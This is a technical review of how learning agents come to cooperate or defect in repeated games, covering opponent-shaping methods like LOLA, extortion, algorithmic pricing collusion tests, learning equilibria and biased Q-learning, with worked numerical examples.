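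According to the main theorem, the rule lowers the threshold in this game to about p* − βp*(1−p*)/10, which is 0.68 for β = 1. However, the paper's table of predictions lists 0.58.

The effect also depends on the baseline, the past average with which the agent compares each payoff. If the baseline equals the agent's current expected payoff, the trust factor does not move the threshold, because it changes the size of the average update but not its direction. A baseline of 5, from better past payoffs, lowers the threshold to 63%, while a baseline of 0, from worse ones, raises it to 74%. The rule may therefore help agents keep cooperating through a bad spell, but it can also make it harder for them to start.

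The experiments do not settle the matter, because the partner never learns and instead draws a new random mixture of stag and hare at every step. Agents with β = 1 learned to hunt stag reliably, while agents using PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, did so about 63% of the time. If the random draws favor neither action, the partner hunts stag half the time. With the payoffs above, stag then earns 0 on average and hare earns 2, so the rule makes the agent keep choosing the worse action.

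In a separate experiment, ordinary risk-neutral agents hunted stag more than 90% of the time even when the partner's noise was as high as 40%, which contradicts the claim that such agents collapse. Agents with β = 1 or 2 did so about 50% of the time. The paper labels β = 1 "risk-averse" in this experiment and "risk-seeking" in the other, so the two results probably concern different rules. Neither experiment tests the rule with two agents that learn from each other, the situation it was designed for.

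The rule also assumes that the safe action's payoff is certain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, always defecting earns more against a cooperative partner than against a defector, so a partner's unpredictability affects the payoffs of both options.

### Threats too rare to learn

Too little defection can also be a problem. Cooperation depends on agents expecting defection to have consequences, but a learner rarely observes those consequences when everyone cooperates. *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025) analyses agents that predict others' behaviour with a deliberately simple model, just as many machine-learning methods keep their models simple to avoid fitting noise.

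In Spiegler's game, players move one after another, and each sees only the previous player's move before deciding whether to cooperate. A player loses θ, which is between 0 and 1, by cooperating and gains 1 if the next player cooperates. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the probability that the next player cooperates by at least θ. In an equilibrium with some cooperation, the increase is exactly θ. If it were larger, everyone would cooperate whatever the previous player had done, so defection would go unpunished.

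A player's predictive model can treat "the last player cooperated" and "the last player defected" as separate cases or merge them. Separating them improves its predictions but adds a complexity cost k. If players cooperate a share x of the time, the model keeps the cases separate only if

x(1−x)θ² ≥ k.

The left side is the prediction error that merging the two cases would add. It shrinks towards zero as cooperation becomes universal, because the model then loses almost no accuracy by ignoring what happens after a defection. But a player whose model merges the cases sees no reason to cooperate.

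For example, with θ = 0.4 and k = 0.02, the condition holds only if x is at most 85%, so at least 15% of moves must be defections to keep the threat in the model. With θ = 0.2, no level of cooperation satisfies the condition. Cooperation is thus harder to sustain when players give up less by cooperating, because it then requires only a small reaction from the next player, which a simple model is more likely to leave out. The belief threshold implies the opposite, since it falls when players give up less.

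Cooperation is even harder to sustain when θ can take many values. Players can generally sustain it at m of those values only if 2km³ ≤ 1. With k = 0.02, they can sustain it at two values at most.

These results are about equilibrium. Spiegler did not train any algorithms, and the players never meet the same partner again. But the Q-learner that Usui and Ueda paired with a fixed grim-trigger partner had the same difficulty: it misjudged defection because it had experienced the consequences only once. Exploration can therefore support cooperation by giving learners repeated experience of what happens after a defection, provided that their strategies return to cooperation afterwards.

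### Learners that anticipate learning

The agents discussed so far treat their partner as part of the environment. An agent could instead account for how its own behaviour affects what the partner learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced this idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA, 2017).

Let x describe the agent's strategy and y the partner's, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. An ordinary policy-gradient learner changes x in the direction ∂V₁/∂x, as if y were fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the partner is about to take an ordinary learning step of its own,

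Δy = η ∂V₂/∂y,

where η is the partner's learning rate. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) sets out, the agent then maximises its payoff after that step, V₁(x, y+Δy), and treats Δy as something that depends on x. This adds a term to its update:

∂V₁/∂x + ∂V₁/∂y × η ∂²V₂/∂x∂y.

Both derivatives of V₁ are taken at the partner's new strategy. The second term is the effect of x on the partner's learning step, multiplied by how much the agent gains from that change.

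In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, suppose the agent cooperates with probability x after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects, while the partner cooperates with a fixed probability y. The average payoffs per round are V₁ = 5y − xy for the agent and V₂ = 5xy − y for the partner. Both x and y start at 0.5.

- An ordinary learner calculates ∂V₁/∂x = −y = −0.5. Reciprocating costs it something and seems to gain it nothing, so it reduces x.
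- A LOLA agent with η = 0.1 expects the partner to raise y by 0.1 × (5x − 1) = 0.15, to 0.65. The first term of its update is −0.65. The second is 4.5 × 0.1 × 5 = 2.25, because more reciprocity would lead the partner to cooperate more. The total is +1.6, so it raises x.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, which the original paper attributes to the extra term. But when two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. It proposes an update that is consistent when both agents look ahead. *LOQA* (2024) adapts the approach to partners that act on Q-values.

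*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that doesn't require calculating the partner's learning step. Its agents observe a long history that covers many of the partner's updates, and learn by trial and error how their own behaviour influences those updates. The method needs no second derivatives and accounts for the partner learning from noisy experience.

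This work also explains why such agents end up cooperating after first learning to exploit others. In the example above, the partner gains from cooperating as long as x is above 0.2. An agent that sets x = 0.3 can therefore teach an ordinary learner to cooperate all the time, while itself cooperating only 30% of the time. The agent gets 4.7 points a round and the partner 0.5, compared with 4 each under full cooperation. Game theorists call this extortion. When two extorting agents meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both do. According to Meulemans and colleagues, agents need to train with both ordinary learners, which give them a reason to abandon mutual defection for extortion, and other learning-aware agents, which turn extortion into cooperation.

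*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with agents that have no built-in model of their partner's learning. The agents are small neural networks that remember everything so far in the current 100-round match. They played half of their matches against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy with one round of memory. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had, so they learned to work it out during the match and adapt.

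This adaptation within a match plays the part of ordinary learning, and it makes the agents open to extortion. The researchers checked the steps separately:

1. An agent that had trained only against fixed strategies learned to find the best reply to each within a match.
2. A new agent that trained against a frozen copy of this agent learned to extort it.
3. Two extorting agents that trained against each other moved towards cooperation.

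Agents that trained with the mixed set of partners learned to cooperate with either of two training methods. They ended in mutual defection if they trained only with another learner, or if they were given information at the start that identified their partner. The game was the same each time (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1). One of the methods used a discount factor of 0.99, at which the game's belief threshold is about 1%, so even an extremely safe game led to defection when the training partners were unsuitable.

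The last of the three steps was unreliable for A2C, a standard actor-critic method. Depending on the random seed, some pairs of extorting agents began to cooperate and later went back to defecting. The successes also involve partners that trained in the same way, in a game with two moves, so they do not show how such agents would fare with unfamiliar learners.

### What a defection costs against a learner

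The belief threshold assumes that a partner responds to defection by following a fixed strategy. A learning partner may also change its strategy in response, and how much it changes depends on its past experience.

Suppose the partner is the Q-learner described earlier, whose table has 150 for cooperating after mutual cooperation and 140 for defecting (R = 40, δ = 0.75, learning rate 0.15). If the player now defects, the partner gets 12 and moves to a state whose best entry is, say, 110. Its value for cooperating falls to 141.7, which is still above 140, so it still prefers to cooperate after mutual cooperation. A second defection soon afterwards, again following mutual cooperation, would lower the value to 134.6, and the partner would then prefer to defect. For it to still prefer cooperating after the second defection, there must be at least twelve rounds of mutual cooperation between the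 two defections.

The loss from one defection can vary widely. Against a partner that always plays win-stay-lose-shift, a player who defects once and then returns to that strategy loses 1.25 points overall. If the defection instead causes a learning partner to defect permanently, the player loses 35 points. An exploring agent cannot tell which loss to expect without knowing the partner's table.

Cooperating alone against a fixed defector loses P−S = 13 points. Against a learner, it also teaches the partner that defecting earns 50 points. An agent's cooperation teaches a learner to cooperate only if that cooperation depends on what the learner does, which is why the extra term in LOLA's update favours reciprocity.

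A player may gain little from cooperating, even with a partner that responds well to it. An extorting partner rewards cooperation just enough to keep it going, so a player gains 0.5 points a round from cooperating with it in the donation game, instead of 4. To calculate a belief threshold for learning agents, one would need to know how likely the partner is to reciprocate, how generously it will do so and how it will revise its strategy after each move.

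## Deviating by move, by policy and by learning rule

Whether cooperation between learning agents is stable depends on what a player can change. The player might change a single move while its partner's policy (the strategy the partner currently follows) stays fixed. It might change its own policy permanently while the partner keeps learning. Or its owner might give it a different learning rule from the start, which affects the policy the partner learns.

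Suppose two Q-learners have both learned win-stay-lose-shift in the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75.

| What the player changes | What the partner does | Effect on the player |
|---|---|---|
| Defects once, then returns to win-stay-lose-shift | Keeps its policy | Loses 1.25 points in total |
| Defects from now on | Keeps learning, and learns to defect | Falls from 40 to 25 points a round |
| Follows an extorting rule from the start | Learns to cooperate all the time | Gets 43.5 points a round instead of 40 |

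The extorting rule cooperates 65% of the time after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. An owner could choose this rule even though it never updates. By cooperating with it, the partner loses at most 13 points now and gains 0.65 × 28 = 18.2 points in the next round, which are worth 13.65 now. A Q-learner that explores enough therefore learns to cooperate, although it gets only 30.2 points a round. So cooperation between the two Q-learners withstands a single defection but not a change of learning rule.

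### One forced move against a frozen partner

Researchers who study pricing algorithms use single-move deviations to test whether high prices depend on a threat of punishment. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, ran this test on soft actor-critic agents, which use neural networks. Two simulated firms saw each other's last price and their own profits. Over 100 training runs of 50,000 periods, their profits ended up on average about 30% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

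The test had three steps:

1. Frick switched off learning and random variation and let the firms play for 50 periods to settle.
2. One firm then had to charge, for one period, the price that earned the most immediately against its rival's last price.
3. Both firms went back to their learned policies, and Frick compared the deviator's profits over 100 periods with what it would have earned without deviating.

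| Training periods | Deviations that did not pay | Median gain | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% | 0.0012% | 0.10% |
| 20,000 | 32% | 0.0042% | 0.11% |
| 30,000 | 29% | 0.0071% | 0.22% |
| 40,000 | 31% | 0.0059% | 0.085% |
| 50,000 | 36% | 0.0029% | 0.06% |

The gains look tiny partly because they are averages over 100 periods. A mean gain of 0.06% adds up to 6% of one period's profit. The share of deviations that were unprofitable is also hard to interpret on its own, because it was highest after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and undercutting could gain little. The later rise from 29% to 36% is within the margin of error.

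The path back to high prices is better evidence of punishment. Where deviating was unprofitable, the rival cut its price for one period, and the two firms then raised their prices step by step, each matching the other, back to their original levels. In one pair that Frick examined in detail, prices recovered this way after small deviations, but after a large one both firms moved to a price near the competitive level and stayed there.

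High prices alone would not have shown any of this. When Frick tried the policy-gradient method PPO, profits rose more than 80% of the way to the monopoly level in about 5,000 periods, but the firms charged high prices whatever their rival did.

Frick also repeated the forced price cut for five periods in a row. Of the deviations that were unprofitable over one period, 83% were still unprofitable over five, so about 30% of all deviations were unprofitable at both lengths. But the rival's policy was frozen throughout, so the rival could not learn from the repeated cuts.

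Testing a deviation against a rival that has stopped learning can make cooperation look weaker or stronger than it is. A firm that always charges a high price fails the test, but if it were still learning, it might cut its price once undercutting had reduced its profits. The test errs in the other direction with the extorting rule, because it misses gains that depend on the partner continuing to learn.

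The test also takes the choice of algorithm as given. Frick notes that Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel treat this choice as a "meta-game" between firms and doubt that Q-learning is a stable choice in it. Simulations in *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) support this doubt, because some more sophisticated algorithms exploited Q-learners that appeared to collude.

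### Equilibrium among learning rules

A 2020 working draft from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, formalises this choice. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the base game, which the agents play, from the learning game, in which their owners each choose a learning rule. Let V₁(σ₁, σ₂) be the first owner's long-run average payoff when the agents use rules σ₁ and σ₂. The two rules form a learning equilibrium if

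V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂) for every alternative rule σ₁′,

and the same holds for the second owner. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2003. It is a stricter test than asking whether two learners reach an equilibrium of the base game. The two Q-learners in the example above do reach one, but their learning rules are not in equilibrium, because either owner could gain by switching to extortion.

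Clifton and Riché constructed a cooperative learning equilibrium in which agents divide time into blocks. In each block, the agents first learn which policies maximise a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of their payoffs, and then follow those policies. If an agent's partner departs from the cooperative learning rule at any point in a block, the agent spends the next block learning and using a policy that punishes the partner, then returns to cooperating.

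The proof requires that each agent can verify that its partner's moves follow from the cooperative rule. It also assumes that no action has irreversible effects, which Clifton and Riché call unrealistic for real-world agents.

They also tested agents that had to infer the partner's learning rule because they could not verify it. These agents compared how well two models fitted the partner's recent moves, one of a cooperative learner and one without that restriction. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two such agents learned to cooperate, while one paired with an ordinary selfish learner ended in mutual defection. In a coin-collecting game, the agent again punished the selfish learner but earned very little itself. The test needed careful tuning, because a partner that took a different but equally good route to a coin could look like a defector.

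### Efficient rules that one deviant can exploit

Agents may have much less information than this. A learning rule is uncoupled if it does not use the other players' payoffs. It is completely uncoupled if it does not use their moves either, so that a player relies only on its own past moves and payoffs. Some completely uncoupled rules still lead players to the outcome with the highest total payoff if everyone uses them. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) studied what happens when one player does not use such a rule.

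They began with an existing rule that labels each player "content" or "discontent". A content player repeats its last move, except in very rare experiments, and usually becomes discontent if its payoff changes. A discontent player chooses its moves at random. After each move it becomes content with probability ε^(1−payoff), where ε is a small number and payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 0.8, R = 0.5, P = 0.2 and S = 0, two discontent players both become content after a given round with probability ε^(2−total payoff). At ε = 0.01, this is 1% after mutual cooperation, 0.4% after one player exploits the other and 0.06% after mutual defection. As ε approaches zero, the ratios between these probabilities grow and the players spend almost all their time cooperating, but the ratios grow slowly. Both players are 2.5 times as likely to become content after mutual cooperation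 as after a given one-sided outcome at ε = 0.01, and 40 times as likely at ε = 10⁻⁸, when a content player experiments at most once in 10¹⁶ rounds. The guarantee of cooperation may therefore take far too long to matter in practice.

The table shows what a player gets in the long run against a partner that uses this rule.

| Player's rule | Outcome | Player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The same rule | Both cooperate | 0.5 |
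| Always cooperate | The partner defects | 0 |
| Always defect | Both defect | 0.2 |
| A rule that settles only for its own best payoff | The player defects and the partner cooperates | 0.8 |

Always defecting fails because the partner learns to defect too. The rule in the last row succeeds because it settles only on exploiting its partner. In Shah and Marden's example, at ε = 0.01, it becomes discontent about once in three rounds of mutual cooperation but only about once in 840 rounds of exploitation. Whenever it becomes discontent, it starts moving at random, which changes the partner's payoff and makes the partner discontent too. The only outcome that lasts is the one in which the partner gets 0, although the partner could have guaranteed itself 0.2 by always defecting.

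A better efficient rule would not solve the problem. Shah and Marden proved that no completely uncoupled rule can both lead its users to the highest total payoff in every interdependent game and leave no player with a reason to switch to another completely uncoupled rule. With two players, a game is interdependent if each can always affect the other's payoff.

In the proof, one player uses any given efficient rule but feeds it false payoffs. These keep the same order as the true ones but exaggerate how much better it is to exploit the partner.

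| Outcome | Deviant's true payoff | Payoff fed to its rule | Partner's payoff | Total that the rules maximise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Only the deviant defects | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Only the partner defects | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

The two agents now behave exactly as they would if the false payoffs were real. Because the rule is efficient in every game, it must lead them to the outcome with the highest total in the last column. In that outcome, the deviant defects, the partner cooperates, and the deviant's true payoff is 0.8 instead of 0.5.

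This argument holds even if players see each other's moves, because they cannot tell from the moves whether the payoffs behind them are genuine. Clifton and Riché avoid the problem because their agents know each other's payoffs and, in the theorem, can check each other's learning. The result also concerns rules that must work in every interdependent game. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player can infer its partner's moves from its own payoffs and play grim trigger. Two such players cooperate, and neither can raise its long-run average payoff by switching.

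### When selfish learning does worse

A selfish learner can also lose out to a less selfish one. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compares two rules for learners that try small random changes to a strategy with one round of memory. Under the selfish rule, a learner keeps a change if it raises the learner's own payoff. The other rule is called fairness-mediated team learning. Under it, a learner mostly keeps changes that raise the two players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are not.

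In a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, two selfish learners mostly ended in mutual defection, and only about 6% of pairs reached mutual cooperation. When at least one learner used the fairer rule, most pairs cooperated. Starting from mutual defection, the fairer learner begins to cooperate a little because that raises the total payoff. Once it cooperates mainly in response to cooperation, its selfish partner gains by cooperating too. Both parts of the rule are necessary, since learners that cared only about the total payoff were exploited.

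McAvoy and colleagues then had the learning rules compete in a population under replicator dynamics. The outcome depended on how many learning steps players had before the rules were compared. Selfish learning always won with fewer than about 20 steps, while the fairer rule took over with more than about 60, even from a very small initial share. In between, either rule could persist once it was common.

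This does not contradict Shah and Marden's theorem. The fairer rule uses the partner's payoff, so it is not uncoupled. Two learners using it can still settle on an inefficient equilibrium in repeated stag hunts. The comparison also includes only a few alternatives, so some other rule might exploit the fairer one.

People seem to care about fairness in a similar way. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against either a generous computer program or an extorting one. Cooperating in every round would have earned them the most against either program. Their cooperation rate rose from 31% to 85% against the generous program but stayed at about a third against the extorting one. Extortion that works on a payoff-maximising learner may therefore fail against people, although the difference in cooperation disappeared when people knew they were playing a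 computer.

A learner can also benefit from a bias towards cooperation without seeing its partner's payoffs. Compte (2023) studied memoryless Q-learners that cooperate whenever the Q-value of cooperating plus a fixed bias exceeds the Q-value of defecting (*Q-learning with biased policy rules*, later retitled *Learned Collusion*). The payoffs were T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = −0.5, and Compte scaled the Q-values so that permanent mutual defection is worth 1. The agents initially preferred to defect and played for 10,000 rounds.

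| Player's bias | Partner's bias | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Player's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.56 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 74% | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 19% | 0.50 | 1.89 |

A player gains from a bias of 0.04 even if its partner has none, because the bias helps both agents escape long spells of mutual defection. Of the five biases that Compte considered, from 0 to 0.08, only 0.04 and 0.06 are equilibria when both players use them.

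A bias of 0.08 probably does so badly because it keeps a learner cooperating with a partner that always defects. Against such a partner, the scaled Q-value of cooperating settles (1−δ)(P−S) below that of defecting. With δ = 0.95, this gap is 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075, so a learner with a bias of 0.06 will stop cooperating but one with a bias of 0.08 will not. The loss from cooperating alone, P−S, therefore limits how large a bias toward cooperation can safely be.

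A bias toward cooperation does not always benefit the agent that has it. When Compte raised S to 0.5 and ran the simulations for 100,000 rounds, the agents escaped mutual defection easily enough without a bias, and having none was the only equilibrium. It also matters which part of a learning rule owners can adjust. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, *Algorithmic collusion under competitive design* (2025) finds that collusion becomes harder when owners choose exploration levels strategically.

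### A belief threshold for two learning rules

The belief threshold, v/(u+v), can be calculated for learning rules as it is for strategies. Here u is what an owner loses by abandoning the cooperative rule when the partner uses it, and v is what an owner loses by using the rule when the partner does not.

If both players use the false payoffs from Shah and Marden's proof, the rules maximise the sum of those payoffs, which is highest when exactly one player defects. If each player is the defector half the time, both average 0.4.

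| | Partner uses true payoffs | Partner distorts payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Player uses true payoffs** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Player distorts payoffs** | 0.8 | 0.4 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, between learning rules. Since u is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, the owner does better by distorting whatever they believe about the partner, so there is no belief threshold.

Compte's simulations with random payoffs give a different kind of table. The average payoffs were T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and random changes raised or lowered both players' payoffs together. The cooperative rule here has a bias of 0.06.

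| | Partner is biased | Partner is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is biased** | 1.77 | 1.19 |
| **Player is unbiased** | 1.54 | 1.27 |

Now u = 0.23 and v = 0.08, so the threshold is 0.08/0.31, or about 26%. These payoffs are simulation averages, and small errors in them would noticeably change the threshold. If the 1.19 were 1.22, the threshold would be 18%.

The size of the bias affects the answer much more. The next table gives the threshold for choosing each bias over no bias, calculated from Compte's payoffs.

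| Bias | Luck affects both players at once | Each player has separate luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Always pays | Always pays |
| 0.06 | 26% | Always pays |
| 0.08 | 63% | 44% |
| 0.10 | Never pays | Never pays |

The average payoffs and the discount factor are the same throughout, and the usual comparison of grim trigger with always defect gives a threshold of 5% for this game. But cooperative learning can look free of risk, moderately risky or hopeless, depending on the version in the table. Separate luck removes the threshold for a bias of 0.06. For a bias of 0.08, it only lowers the threshold from 63% to 44%, so an owner still needs some confidence that the partner is biased too.

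A comparison of two rules can also miss a third that is better than both. Suppose luck affects both players at once, and an owner thinks the partner is equally likely to have a bias of 0.08 or none. An unbiased learner earns 1.49 on average and one with a bias of 0.08 earns 1.44, so the unbiased rule is risk-dominant. But a learner with a bias of 0.04 earns 1.57. A bias of 0.04 is also a better reply to an unbiased partner than no bias, so two unbiased learners are not in equilibrium once this rule is available.

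The threshold also depends on the time horizon. In the simulations by McAvoy and colleagues, the threshold for the fairer rule falls from 100% to zero as the number of learning steps rises from about 20 to about 60.

Clifton and Riché use long-run averages, which remove the need to pick a horizon but leave out some of the risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, their punishing agent and a selfish learner ended in mutual defection. If two selfish learners would also have ended there, v and the threshold are both zero. But the punishing agent may have cooperated alone for thousands of rounds before it detected its partner's learning rule, and an owner with a limited budget would have to bear that loss.
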